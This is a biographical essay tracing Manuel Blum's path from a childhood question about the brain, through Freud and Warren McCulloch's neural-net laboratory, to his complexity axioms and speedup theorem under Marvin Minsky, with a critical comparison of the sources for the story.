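# How Manuel Blum came to study consciousness

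## A childhood question about the brain

Manuel Blum is a Venezuelan-born American computer scientist and one of the founders of computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or other resources a computation needs. He was born in Caracas in 1938, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and then at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1995 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave him the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on complexity and its uses in cryptography and program checking (using an algorithm to verify that a program is correct). In its announcement, which Madden (1995) forwarded to a mailing list, the ACM highlighted the theme that limits on computing power have practical benefits. For example, a coded message stays secret because reading it without the key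 would take more computation than an eavesdropper can carry out.

Manuel Blum says he has wanted to understand the mind since he was about seven, and he now works full-time on consciousness with his wife, the mathematician and computer scientist Lenore Blum. The fullest account of how that interest began is Sheon Han's 2023 profile in MIT Technology Review, *How this Turing Award–winning researcher became a legendary academic advisor*.

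### Losing two languages

Blum's parents were Jews from Romania who had settled in Venezuela, and they spoke German at home. In 1942 the family moved to the Bronx. The United States was at war with Germany and people there did not want to hear German, so the family switched to Spanish. Blum soon lost his German, and then forgot his Spanish when he had to learn English for school. For a while, he told MIT Technology Review, he was listening to two languages and understanding neither. He remembers noticing that he had no language and wondering how he could think, and he concluded that thinking does not need language.

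This argument is shaky. A small child between languages still knows some of each, and Blum reports the thought in the words of an adult theorist. But of his childhood stories, this one is the most closely related to consciousness, because in it he pays attention to his own thinking.

Blum's second-grade teacher warned his mother that he might manage to finish high school but might not go to college. Han thinks the boy's trouble with languages was the likely reason. Blum wanted to be smarter and asked his father how. His father told him to find out how the brain works. It is doubtful that this knowledge would make someone smarter, but the answer gave the boy a question to work on. Han treats the conversation as the start of Blum's interest in consciousness, although the question was about the brain and intelligence, and consciousness is a different, or at least narrower, subject.

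### What Blum means by consciousness

In his 2017 Heidelberg Laureate Forum lecture, *Can a Machine be Conscious?*, Blum defined consciousness as whatever a person is aware of, awake or dreaming: sights, sounds, feelings and, "most especially, your own private inner speech". Because it includes dreams, this definition differs from the medical one, under which a sleeping person is not fully conscious.

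The definition is easiest to understand through examples of what it excludes. At a party you see someone you know but can't remember her name. You are conscious of the question. Half an hour later, while you're talking to somebody else, the name comes to you. Your brain must have kept searching without your noticing. Blum also described blindsight. People with damage to V1, a region at the back of the brain, report that they see nothing, yet they can cross a room without hitting obstacles or put a finger on a dot on a screen. Visual information guides their movements without their being aware of it.

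A listener in Heidelberg objected that nobody can define consciousness or free will so easily. Blum replied that computer scientists often take a term, define it, and then prove theorems about it. That is a fair defence of a working definition, but this one relies on the word "aware", so it would explain little to anybody who did not already know what awareness is. His remark that all of us seem to have inner speech is also open to question. Blum and Blum (2021), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*, cite work by the psychologists Hurlburt and Akhter on "unsymbolized" thinking, in which a person has a definite thought without putting it into words or pictures. Their example is a woman wondering whether a friend will pick her up in his car or his truck. This sounds much like what Blum remembers from the Bronx. In Heidelberg he allowed for such thinking by using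 the word "speech" broadly. He said a dog could have inner speech too, though it would not be English.

### MIT and the year of Freud

Blum entered MIT in the mid-1950s. He chose electronic engineering because he was thinking of going into robotics, he told the Italian mathematician Piergiorgio Odifreddi (2017) in an interview for the newspaper *La Repubblica*. His first year went badly. Before college he had attended a military academy, where he learned to study by memorizing, and he was trying to learn physics the same way. A friend told him to memorize only *F* = *ma* and a few things like it, and to derive any other formula when he needed it.

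For example, suppose a constant force *F* pushes a body of mass *m* that starts at rest. The acceleration is *a* = *F*/*m*, so the speed after a time *t* is *at*. Since the speed rises evenly from zero, the distance covered is the average speed times the time, or ½*at*². A student who can take those steps doesn't need to memorize the last formula, and also knows when it fails, for instance when the force changes along the way. Blum's grades began to climb. He told MIT Technology Review that he had gone from being "a Xerox machine" to being a thinker. As a boy he had asked how to get smarter, and by his own account a friend's advice on how to study eventually helped him, advice that didn't involve any knowledge of the brain.

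He was still pursuing his father's question, though. He believed at the time that psychoanalysis was the right way to understand the brain, and he took a course in which he read several volumes of the Standard Edition, the English translation of Sigmund Freud's psychological works. He recalls spending a year on Freud.

Freud, a Viennese physician who died in 1939, held that much of mental life is unconscious, and that wishes and memories people cannot call up at will still shape what they dream, say and do. In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900) he argued that a dream fulfils a wish in disguise, and he looked for similar hidden causes behind slips of the tongue and nervous symptoms. The analyst works back to the cause by having the patient say whatever comes to mind. A student who wanted to know how a brain thinks could take from this the useful ideas that most of the brain's work is unconscious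 and that even thoughts which seem senseless have causes. The idea of hidden thoughts and desires goes back to antiquity, as the radio programme Philosophy Talk's *What Has Replaced Freud?* (2021) points out. Freud made it popular, but researchers have since largely abandoned his version as unscientific and short of evidence.

Blum could not get a mechanism from Freud. Freud explained mental states by other mental states, such as a dream by a wish and the wish by a memory. He did not explain how nerve cells might store the memory or turn the wish into a dream. He had tried to in an 1895 draft that treated the mind as quantities of excitation passing between neurons, but he abandoned it and never published it. An engineering student interested in robots would have found nothing in the theory that he could build. The theory was also hard to test, because an ingenious analyst can find a wish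 behind almost any dream.

That is a reconstruction, and Blum's own explanation is much less detailed. He told Odifreddi that he came to see psychoanalysis was not quite the right way, and that his professor noticed he was dissatisfied and sent him to the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, a well-known opponent of Freud. Blum did not reject Freud entirely. Blum and Blum list *The Interpretation of Dreams* among the psychological approaches to consciousness. Recalling a name half an hour late also involves an unconscious process, although that process is a search and need not involve a forbidden wish.

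### Turing machines, computability and complexity

Mathematicians already had an exact way to describe a process step by step. In the 1930s Alan Turing, an English mathematician, defined an imaginary machine with an unlimited tape, divided into squares that hold one symbol each. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it reads the symbol in the current square, and a fixed table of rules, the transition function δ, settles what happens next:

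δ(state, symbol read) = (new state, symbol to write, move left or right)

Blum and Blum give the usual seven-part definition: the set of states, the input alphabet, the tape alphabet, the function δ, a start state, a state in which the machine halts and accepts the input, and a state in which it halts and rejects the input.

For example, a machine that tests whether a row of 1s has an even length needs two working states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". Each time it reads a 1, it switches state and moves one square to the right. When it reaches a blank square, it accepts if the state is "even" and rejects if the state is "odd". More complex tables can do arithmetic or play chess. Computer scientists generally accept that a Turing machine with enough time and tape can compute anything any computer can.

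Computability theory, called recursive function theory when Blum was a student, is the study of which problems Turing machines can and cannot solve. Turing showed, for example, that no machine can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop.

Complexity theory studies the resources, such as time, that machines need to solve the problems they can solve. Blum and Blum contrast two such problems. Maximum matching involves forming as many pairs as possible from a group whose members each accept only some of the others, and known methods do this quickly even for large groups. Satisfiability, or SAT, involves finding out whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. A computer can solve SAT by trying every choice, but *n* variables allow 2ⁿ choices. For *n* = 100, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, more than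 any computer could try.

If thinking is a kind of computing, the distinction also applies to brains, because an animal has to act in time. Blum gave Odifreddi a more general reason for applying computer science to the subject. It allows precise definitions, which people may accept or reject, but they can derive consequences from them and test those consequences by experiment.

### How good the evidence is

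Everything known about the childhood episodes comes from Blum's much later accounts. A version was circulating by June 2005, about sixty years after he was in second grade. In Computational Complexity's *Understanding "Understanding"* (2005), a blogger whose adviser had been Blum's student summarized a talk Blum gave the day before. In that summary, Blum's father tells him that understanding how the mind works would help him academically.

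In *Notes on McCulloch-Pitts*, from December 1977, Blum wrote about McCulloch and his collaborator Walter Pitts but did not mention his own childhood, Freud or consciousness. The ACM's 1995 announcement has no childhood story either. Little can be concluded from these omissions, because neither occasion called for the story and, for most of those years, consciousness was not a respectable subject for a scientist. USENIX's 2017 speaker biography, *Manuel Blum*, starts his career in McCulloch's laboratory and also leaves out the childhood, although by then he had been telling the story in public for at least twelve years.

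Two related sources date from 2024. The World Science Festival's *Manuel Blum* is a speaker's biography. The Gradient's *Manuel & Lenore Blum* is a podcast interview of more than two hours. Its published outline begins with Blum's interest in consciousness and goes on to his move "from memorization to derivation".

| Year | Source | What set him going | Freud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Computational Complexity, a listener's summary | Father: understanding the mind would help him academically | No mention |
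| 2017 | Heidelberg Laureate Forum, lecture | Interested in consciousness "since I was a kid" | No mention |
| 2017 | Odifreddi, interview | Father: explain how the brain works, to show he was clever | Courses on the complete works |
| 2021 | Blum and Blum, authors' note | Teacher's warning; the "mind/body problem" | A year |
| 2023 | MIT Technology Review, profile | Teacher's warning, then father's answer | One course, several volumes |
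| 2024 | World Science Festival, biography | Teacher's warning; "the mind" | A year |

The versions fit together fairly well. Whenever Blum explains how his interest began, he says that a parent or teacher prompted it in childhood. But he describes his father's advice as a help with schoolwork in 2005, a way to prove himself in 2017 and a way to become smart in 2023, so the father's words shouldn't be quoted as a verbatim record. Blum also variously gives the subject as the mind, the brain and the mind/body problem, a philosopher's term that a boy of seven is unlikely to have used. His father doesn't mention consciousness in any of these versions. Blum may well have been curious about it as a child, as he said in Heidelberg, but he may also have read a later interest back into an earlier one.

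All six accounts go back to Blum, and the 2024 biography repeats the 2021 note almost word for word. They show that he has told the same story for about twenty years, but they cannot show that his memory of the 1940s is right. The account of his year studying Freud is somewhat more reliable, because he was a college student by then and the three independent tellings differ only over whether he took one course or several.

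Peking University's biographical note, *Manuel Blum*, appears to contradict the Bronx episode. It says he came to the United States in the mid-1950s to study at MIT. If that was his first arrival, he could not have attended an American second grade in the 1940s. But MIT Technology Review also reports that he and Lenore met as children in Venezuela, so the family probably went back there after its years in New York, which would make the arrival in the note his second. McCulloch is the first person in the story whose connection with Blum appears in the older documents. Blum retold one of McCulloch's favourite stories in 1977, about how the young Pitts turned up in Chicago, and the ACM mentioned McCulloch in 1995.

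## Warren McCulloch's laboratory and the theory of neural nets

Warren McCulloch was about sixty when Blum went to see him. He had worked as a psychiatrist in New York before he experimented on animal brains at Yale. He called his subject "experimental epistemology", the use of experiments to study how a brain can know anything. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who later supervised Blum's doctorate, remembered him in an interview for Web of Stories as "a very dramatic world class actor figure".

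Blum's professor had told him to introduce himself to McCulloch. Blum read some of McCulloch's papers and proved a couple of theorems in mathematical biophysics (his MIT Technology Review profile doesn't say which), and McCulloch took him on. "Anything I wanted to do, he was supportive," Blum told the magazine. The MIT library's catalogue lists Blum, McCulloch and Pitts among the contributors to *Neurophysiology*, a laboratory report dated 15 January 1960, so Blum had joined by the age of 21.

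The laboratory did both experiments and mathematics. In January 1955 its main experimental interest was how one nerve cell passes a signal to the next. An axon, the long fibre that carries a nerve cell's impulses, splits into branches near its end. McCulloch, Andrew and colleagues reported in *Neurophysiology* that an impulse doesn't always enter every branch, and that activity in neighbouring fibres easily changes the odds that it will. One signal could therefore block another from reaching the receiving cell, an effect that Blum later used in his theorems. For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), members of the group recorded from a frog's optic nerve and found fibres that respond to small dark moving objects, such as flies. They also built an electronic neuron from a neon tube, with one input that raised its rate of firing and another that lowered it.

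Blum worked on the mathematical side. In January 1963, *Neurophysiology*, by McCulloch, Goodall and colleagues, listed him under "Basic Theory" in a group of five that sought a logical and mathematical theory of "computation such as the brain performs".

### The formal neuron

That theory began with McCulloch and Pitts's *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, published in 1943. A nerve cell either fires an impulse or doesn't, and McCulloch and Pitts saw that they could treat firing as "true" and silence as "false". They replaced the real cell with a much simpler one, the formal neuron. Time moves in steps. Some inputs excite the neuron and others inhibit it, and each neuron has a threshold, θ. It fires at time *t* + 1 if, at time *t*,

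number of active exciting inputs ≥ θ, and no inhibiting input is active.

Suppose that A and B both excite a neuron. If θ = 2, the neuron fires only when both are active, so it computes "A and B". If θ = 1, either is enough, so the neuron computes "A or B". If instead A excites the neuron, B inhibits it, and θ = 1, the neuron fires only when A is active and B is not, so it computes "A and not B".

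A net of formal neurons needs inhibition to compute "A and not B". Suppose a net has only excitatory connections and runs twice from the same starting state, with A active both times and B active only in the second run. Every neuron that fires at the first step of the first run also fires at that step of the second, because it receives at least as much excitation. The same is then true at each later step, so activating B can never switch the net's output off, as "A and not B" requires. Of the sixteen logical functions of two inputs, nets without inhibition can compute only six: "A and B", "A or B", A by itself, B by itself, "always" and "never".

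With inhibition, a few neurons together can compute functions that a single neuron cannot, such as "A or B but not both". A single neuron that adds up its inputs fails even if the weights, *a* for A and *b* for B, can be any positive or negative numbers. It must not fire when neither input is active, so θ is greater than 0. It must fire on A alone and on B alone, so *a* ≥ θ and *b* ≥ θ. But then *a* + *b* ≥ 2θ, which is more than θ, so the neuron also fires when both are active. Three neurons can compute the function. One computes "A and not B", another computes "B and not A", and a third, with θ = 1, fires if either of them does.

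Nets can also have loops. A neuron with θ = 1 that excites itself keeps firing after a single impulse, which records that the impulse came. A net of *n* neurons has 2ⁿ possible patterns of firing, and its present pattern and inputs determine the next pattern, much as a Turing machine's table determines its next state. McCulloch later described the main result as proof that such nets can compute any number that a Turing machine can compute with a finite tape. A student who had found no mechanism in Freud could find one here, but it was a mechanism for logic, and nobody had shown that thoughts or feelings work the same way.

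### Blum's notes of 1977

In his notes of December 1977 for an edition of McCulloch's collected works, Blum explained what he valued in the paper. The notes open with McCulloch's story about Pitts, who ran away from home at fifteen and met a man called Bert, who was Bertrand Russell, in Chicago. Russell sent him to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Pitts read Carnap's book and told him that one paragraph was not clear. Carnap, who used "not clear" to mean "nonsense", reread it and found it was not clear to him either. Retelling may have embellished the story.

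The notes then praise the paper for uniting "man and machine". Blum gives its main result as follows: a certain system of logic can describe every neural net, and every expression in that system describes a net. He singles out inhibition, because neurophysiologists objected at the time that there was no evidence for it in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but "the mathematics demanded inhibition", and researchers later found it.

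Blum's account makes the mathematics seem more predictive than it was. The neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin, who worked in the same laboratory, recalls in *Introduction to Volume I* of the collected works that the idea of inhibition went back to the nineteenth century and that David Lloyd had already demonstrated it in motor neurons, the cells that drive muscles. Lloyd's work impressed McCulloch, and he and Pitts supposed that the same principle held elsewhere in the nervous system. The two accounts are compatible, since Blum wrote only about the cortex. But the proof can show only that a net needs inhibition somewhere to compute "A and not B", not that the inhibition is in the cortex.

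Blum's most general point is that connections "count for more than the idiosyncrasies of the individual components". He recalls that McCulloch used to say that the intelligence of the system lies in the complexity of its circuitry. In their 1943 paper, McCulloch and Pitts supported this idea by showing that many different assumptions about how single neurons behave are equivalent. For any net built on one assumption, there is a net built on another that gives the same results, though perhaps not in the same time. Blum's example is the mathematician Anatol Rapoport's more elaborate model neurons, which nets of the simple kind can imitate. We can therefore ignore many details of a brain's cells when studying what it could compute, but not when studying how fast it computes.

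### Reliable nets from unreliable neurons

By the time Blum arrived, McCulloch had turned to the question of how a brain can be reliable when its neurons are erratic. Blum's paper "Properties of a Neuron with Many Inputs" dates from this period and was presented at a symposium on bionics in September 1960. McCulloch gave the fullest description of Blum's results in a talk of about 1962, *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise* ("anastomotic" means richly cross-connected).

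One kind of disturbance shifts every threshold at once. McCulloch estimated that ether raises thresholds in the cortex and spinal cord by about 200 per cent, yet a patient under surgical anaesthesia keeps breathing. *Neurophysiology*, an earlier laboratory report by McCulloch, Gesteland and colleagues from about 1957, uses the example of people who still speak correctly after drinking enough absinthe to alter the threshold of every neuron. McCulloch called a net "logically stable" if it still computes the same function when all its thresholds rise or fall together, even though each neuron then computes a different one.

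A net of three neurons can do this for "A and B". In these nets, inhibition subtracts from excitation instead of blocking it completely, and a neuron with a threshold of zero or less can fire without any input.

- P adds 1 for A and 1 for B, and its threshold is 2.
- Q subtracts 1 for A and 1 for B, and its threshold is 0.
- R, the output, adds 1 if P fires and subtracts 2 if Q fires, and its threshold is 1.

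Now lower every threshold by 1. In the table, 1 means that a neuron fires and 0 that it is silent.

| Active inputs | P and Q before | R before | P and Q after | R after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| A only, or B only | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

P has changed from "A and B" to "A or B", and Q from "neither" to "not both", but the two errors cancel, so R still fires only when both inputs are active. If the thresholds fall by one more step, R fires all the time, and if they rise one step above their original values, it never fires. McCulloch compared these extremes to convulsion and coma.

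He had worked this out for neurons with two inputs. He told his audience that Blum had "cleaned up the problem" for suitable nets of neurons with any number of inputs, which matters because real neurons can have thousands. To get the widest possible stable range, the nets need one incoming fibre to block another, an effect the laboratory had found where axons branch. This blocking also lets a single neuron compute more. For example, if A and B each excite a neuron with θ = 1, and each blocks the other's signal on the way, the neuron computes "A or B but not both" on its own.

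Blum used this blocking to prove that for any function of any finite number of inputs he could design a net whose neurons have a small fixed threshold, such as 1 or 0. Small thresholds make neurons less prone to mistakes when the threshold drifts. If a neuron must fire at 100 units of excitation but not at 99, its threshold is best set at 99.5, and a drift of 1 per cent moves it by about one unit, enough to cause mistakes. If the neuron only has to distinguish 1 from 0, with its threshold at 0.5, the same drift is harmless. One per cent was a realistic figure, since the physiologist Bert Verveen had measured fluctuations of about that size in fairly thick axons and larger ones in thin axons.

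Blum also calculated how much error a net can tolerate. In the example above, before the thresholds shift, P and Q never fire together, so it doesn't matter what R would do if they did. McCulloch called such a case a "don't-care" condition. Blum considered nets with *N* inputs, *N* neurons in the first layer and one output neuron, computing the hardest functions, which are true for exactly half of the possible input patterns. He worked out what fraction of each first-layer neuron's cases can be don't-cares without causing errors, and then what fraction of the output neuron's cases can be don't-cares in addition. Both fractions rise as the net becomes more richly connected. At *N* = 40 both are about 80 per cent, and at *N* = 100 they are 90 per cent for the first layer and 98 per cent for the output.

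Blum also worked on single neurons. A threshold neuron "realizes" a function if some choice of weights and threshold makes it fire in exactly the right cases. In 1961 Michael Arbib, another student in the group, showed in McCulloch, Brown and colleagues' *Neurophysiology* that a single neuron can realize at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ × C(2ⁿ, *n*) of the 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions of *n* inputs, where C(2ⁿ, *n*) is the number of ways to pick *n* things out of 2ⁿ. For *n* = 5 the limit is about 13 million out of 4.3 billion, or 0.3 per cent, and the share shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Arbib had a procedure for testing whether a neuron can realize a given function, but he found the number of steps "discouraging". He wrote that Blum had proved several theorems on the question and was looking for a more elegant algorithm. So Blum was already looking for a better way to solve a problem that a machine could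 solve, but only in a great many steps. This is close to the concerns of complexity theory, though no statement by Blum connects the two.

The theory's biological assumptions have held up less well than its mathematics. Jack Cowan, who worked on the same problem in the laboratory, recalled in *Neuronal Nets* that the group had assumed a neuron with many connections is as reliable as one with few. The group had also treated its units as single, very complicated neurons, which Cowan thought were better understood as sets of simpler cells. He thought ambiguity in what a brain senses, and perhaps faulty wiring, was a harder problem for it than random misfiring. Cowan's correction fits Blum's 1977 remark about connections better than Blum's own theorems do, because the theorems depended on giving the single neuron an extra power.

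### Consciousness forbidden

None of this work was about consciousness. Blum and Blum write that when Blum told McCulloch and Pitts he wanted to study it, they told him "in no uncertain terms that he was verboten [forbidden] to do so - and why". This is hard to reconcile with Blum's memory that McCulloch supported anything he wanted to do.

Blum and Blum don't record the reasons. In his profile of Blum, Han writes that many people at the time thought subjective experience unfit for scientific study, and that few tools existed for studying it. Functional MRI, which maps activity in a living brain, did not exist until 1990. These reasons explain why the subject was taboo in general and remained so for decades. But Han doesn't attribute either reason to McCulloch or Pitts, and they may have had others.

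The mind must have been an acceptable subject in McCulloch's laboratory, since the *Collected Works of Warren McCulloch* includes "Why the Mind Is in the Head", "How Nervous Structures Have Ideas" and "Machines That Think and Want". According to Lettvin, McCulloch's lifelong problem came from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that the mind gives form to what the senses deliver. McCulloch wanted to know what mechanism could do that. He was sure that the brain was purely a mechanism and that its impulses were responsible for all perception, thought and memory. His earlier experiments had encouraged him. When he and the physiologist Dusser de Barenne put strychnine on a small patch of a cat's cortex, the cells there fired together, and the cat turned and bit the part of its body represented by that patch, as if it felt something there.

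The theory also had consequences for what a mind can know. When an "A or B" neuron fires, the cells that receive only its signal get no record of which input was active. Lettvin considered it one of the theory's basic principles that a net can't recover information it has lost. Someone could accept all these claims about knowledge without having any view on why seeing or feeling pain is a conscious experience.

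### *The Past of a Delusion*

McCulloch was much more hostile to psychoanalysis, which Blum had just spent a year on. In 1953 he wrote *The Past of a Delusion* for the Chicago Literary Club, parodying the title of Freud's attack on religion, *The Future of an Illusion*. McCulloch argued that psychoanalysts had become a sect that controlled the city's teaching hospitals, and that trainees had to pay for their own analysis and come out of it converted. He wrote that two-thirds of neurotic patients recover with almost any treatment or none, and that analysts would not disclose how many of theirs did.

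McCulloch's main scientific objection to psychoanalysis was that its data depend on its theory. He argued that the analyst's expectations shape what patients say in "free" association, just as inquisitors obtained confessions of the heresies they were looking for. Because the data change with the theory, they can't test it. He also complained that Freud never said where in the brain to look for the id or the ego (Freud's names for the instinctive and the reasoning parts of the mind). By contrast, McCulloch's own proposals about how the cortex recognizes a shape at any size required specific events at specific places and times, so experiments could refute them.

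The objection about data is serious and doesn't depend on McCulloch's view of the brain. The demand for a location is weaker, because a description of what a system does can be correct before anybody knows which parts do it. McCulloch and Pitts themselves proved in their 1943 paper that nets with given abilities exist, without finding one in a brain. Much of the rest is abuse. McCulloch uses Freud's childhood, engagement and quarrels to ridicule him, although he condemns Freud for making the same kind of argument from a man's history.

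As an alternative, McCulloch wrote that ideas to guide research on the mind were coming from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and from the young designers of high-speed computers. He thought that building machines that can have ideas, make plans and predict the results of their acts would give people "a better guess" at how brains do the things we call mental. Blum's later work on consciousness follows a similar plan. He and Lenore Blum cite the essay in a footnote to explain why they call McCulloch "the great anti-Freud" neurophysiologist, but the footnote doesn't establish that Manuel Blum read the essay as a student.

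### A lasting tie

Blum stayed despite the ban. In 2025 Lenore Blum posted a photograph from her and Manuel's wedding day, 30 July 1961, in which McCulloch and his wife, Rook, sit at the table with the couple while both sets of parents stand behind. The Blums' son, Avrim, now also a computer scientist, spent the first two years of his life at MIT, partly in his mother's office in the mathematics department and partly in his father's in McCulloch's laboratory. Manuel Blum wrote his own *Neurophysiology* report in July 1964, the year he received his doctorate. In 1967 McCulloch, Binford and colleagues' *Neurophysiology* still listed "Prof. M. Blum" among the laboratory's staff.

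McCulloch died in 1969. When Han visited the Blums in Pittsburgh in 2023, he noticed a photograph of McCulloch behind Blum's desk and asked why it had such a prominent place. "Because he is always with me," Blum said. Lenore added that McCulloch had been his "spiritual father in every way".

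## Marvin Minsky, computability and the years on other problems

Blum entered graduate school as an electrical engineer and left in 1964 with a doctorate in mathematics. According to his official biography on Peking University's site, he moved on to logic and computability theory "for the insight it gave him on brains and thinking". The biography doesn't explain the insight, but McCulloch and Pitts's work suggests an answer. If a brain is a net of formal neurons, it can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't, so every theorem about the limits of Turing machines also applies to brains.

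Logic also explains how a machine can work with a description of itself. Blum told Odifreddi that he still remembers an exercise in designing a machine that reproduces itself, from *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, the book Minsky was writing at the time. The solution starts with a universal constructor, a machine that can build any machine from its description. Given its own description, it builds another constructor. It can then copy the description without interpreting it and pass the copy on, so that the new machine can reproduce too. Because the description is copied separately, it doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on for ever.

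### Minsky and his AI group

Minsky had moved from brains to abstract machines before Blum did. According to MIT's *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky*, in 1952 he described the SNARC, an electronic neural net that, when "rewarded", made recently used pathways easier to use again, and his 1954 doctoral thesis was about neural nets as models of the brain. He also knew McCulloch well, and in Web of Stories' *Warren McCulloch*, recorded in 2011, he remembers spending most of a year "just hanging around him" around the time the AI laboratory was starting.

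According to MIT Technology Review, Marvin Minsky often dropped by McCulloch's laboratory to demonstrate new machines and discuss mathematical problems, and he had an office full of mechanical hands. Blum had become captivated by recursive function theory and was looking for a thesis adviser. Han writes that Blum "found" Minsky but does not say how Blum asked him.

Minsky and John McCarthy started MIT's AI group in 1959. One of its students, James Slagle, wrote a program in 1961 that solved first-year calculus problems, and another, Daniel Bobrow, wrote one in 1964 that solved algebra problems stated in English. Minsky also built robotic hands that could "feel" and "see", according to the introduction to his Discover magazine interview.

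Supervision seems to have been light. DCL, who worked with Minsky and McCarthy from 1959 to 1962, calls them "the world's laziest teachers" in *Marvin Minsky’s Legacy of Students and Ideas* (2016) and repeats a story that they never read a student's thesis until just before the oral defence. DCL adds that Minsky was the more diligent of the two and gave good advice.

Minsky was a sensible choice for a thesis on logic because he was proving theorems about computability. Lipton (2016), in *Minsky The Theorist*, describes one about machines with counters instead of a tape. A counter holds a whole number, and the machine can add 1 to it, subtract 1 from it, or check whether it is zero. One counter is not enough to compute everything a Turing machine can, but Minsky proved that two are, if the input is suitably encoded.

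The machine packs several numbers into one by storing *a*, *b* and *c* as 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ in the first counter. If *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 0, that is 18. Adding 1 to *b* means multiplying by 3, so the machine repeatedly takes 1 from the first counter and adds 3 to the second, until the first is empty and the second holds 54. To test whether *b* is zero, it divides by 3 in a similar way and checks for a remainder.

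### Blum's two axioms

The number of steps a computation takes depends on the machine. In his thesis, Blum wanted to prove theorems that would hold for every machine and every reasonable measure of the resources a computation uses. He published the work in 1967 as "A Machine-Independent Theory of the Complexity of Recursive Functions". In 1959 and 1960, the logician Michael Rabin had proposed axioms for the difficulty of computing. Hartmanis and Hopcroft wrote in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (1971) that Rabin's work influenced Blum's.

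Number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let φᵢ(*n*) be the output of program *i* on input *n*, and let Φᵢ(*n*) be the cost of that computation. Blum required two things of a cost:

1. Φᵢ(*n*) is defined exactly when program *i* halts on input *n*.
2. There is a procedure that decides, for any *i*, *n* and *m*, whether Φᵢ(*n*) = *m*.

Running time satisfies both. A program has a final step count exactly when it halts. You can check whether that count is 1,000 by running the program for 1,000 steps and seeing whether it halts on the last one. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because a program still running after 1,000 steps may or may not halt later.

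Memory also satisfies the axioms, provided that memory use is left undefined for a program that loops for ever, even if it uses only a few squares of tape. The second axiom is less obvious here, because there may be no outward sign that a program is looping. But a Turing machine with 10 states and 2 symbols, confined to 5 squares, has only 10 × 5 × 2⁵ = 1,600 possible configurations. If it runs for more than 1,600 steps without halting or leaving those squares, it has repeated a configuration and will loop for ever.

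Suppose we measure a program's complexity by its output. The first axiom holds, because a program has a final output exactly when it halts, but the second fails. We can change any program so that, if it halts, it outputs 0 instead of its answer. A procedure that could decide whether the new program's output is 0 could also decide whether the old program halts, which Turing had shown to be impossible in general. Hartmanis and Hopcroft use the same argument against a measure that assigns 0 to every computation that halts.

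The axioms still allow some odd measures, such as the square of the running time, but Blum proved that any two measures are related. Some computable function *r* limits how large the complexity in one measure can be, given the input and the complexity in the other. Hartmanis and Hopcroft point out that this doesn't mean much in practice, because *r* may grow enormously fast. They also concede that people with a particular problem to solve may care far more about its complexity in a specific measure.

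### The speedup theorem

It seems natural to define the difficulty of a function as the cost of the best program for it. Blum's speedup theorem shows that some functions have no best program. However large an improvement we ask for, there is a function for which every program can be improved by that much on all sufficiently large inputs. In symbols, for every computable function *r* there is a computable function *f* such that, for every program *i* that computes *f*, another program *j* also computes *f*, and

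Φᵢ(*n*) ≥ *r*(Φⱼ(*n*)) for all but finitely many *n*.

Suppose programs are compared by running time and *r*(*m*) = 2ᵐ. If a program for *f* takes 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps on some large enough input, another takes at most 65,536 steps, and a third at most 16. The improvements eventually run out on any one input, but there can always be a faster program because each new one may be faster only from some larger input onward.

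Hartmanis and Hopcroft give a proof that uses memory as the measure of complexity. They choose a function *h* that grows so fast that *h*(*n*) is always greater than *r*(*h*(*n* − 1)), and then define *f* one input at a time. For input *n*, they look for the first program *i*, not yet crossed off, that uses fewer than *h*(*n* − *i*) squares of tape. They make *f*(*n*) different from that program's output and cross the program off. If they find no such program, *f*(*n*) is 0. A program *i* that computes *f* is never crossed off, so it must use at least *h*(*n* − *i*) squares on all large enough inputs.

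A program for *f* can use less memory by skipping the low-numbered programs, which have the largest memory limits and so take the most memory to check. Each of the first *k* programs is crossed off at most once, so after some input no more of them will be crossed off. The new program can keep a table of everything up to that point and then check only programs numbered above *k*, for which *h*(*n* − *k*) squares are enough. With *k* = *i* + 1, it needs at most *h*(*n* − *i* − 1) squares, and *r* of that number is less than the *h*(*n* − *i*) squares that program *i* needs.

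The proof doesn't establish when the last crossing-off among the first *k* programs happens, so it gives no way to write the table. Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that for large speedups no method can list the faster programs. They also imagine a fast computer and one that performs one operation every hundred years. For some functions, every program on the fast computer is slower on large inputs than some program on the slow one, though it may be impossible to find that program.

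Many functions cannot be sped up in this way, and the theorem has no direct bearing on how a brain works. But Blum's original proof has something in common with the self-reproducing machine, because it used the recursion theorem, which shows that a program can be written to use its own description.

### Did Minsky shape Blum's interest in the mind?

By the time Minsky became his adviser, Blum had already spent a year on Freud and told McCulloch and Pitts that he wanted to study consciousness. His thesis isn't about AI, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft name Rabin, not Minsky, as an influence on its axioms. Minsky may have helped in conversation, since he knew the mathematics. In another Web of Stories recording, Minsky says the logician Martin Davis once phoned him to say that Minsky could probably solve "Post's problem". Minsky had never heard of it, but he then solved it. He thought he had sometimes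 steered students to problems in the same way, but he couldn't remember the cases.

Blum says much less about Minsky than about McCulloch. He told Odifreddi that McCulloch changed his life and that Pitts was "fundamental" for him because Pitts taught him the importance of books. When he spoke about Minsky, he mentioned the thesis, the book and the exercise. The World Science Festival's biography calls McCulloch Blum's "intellectual mentor" and says Blum was "fortunate" to have Minsky as his adviser.

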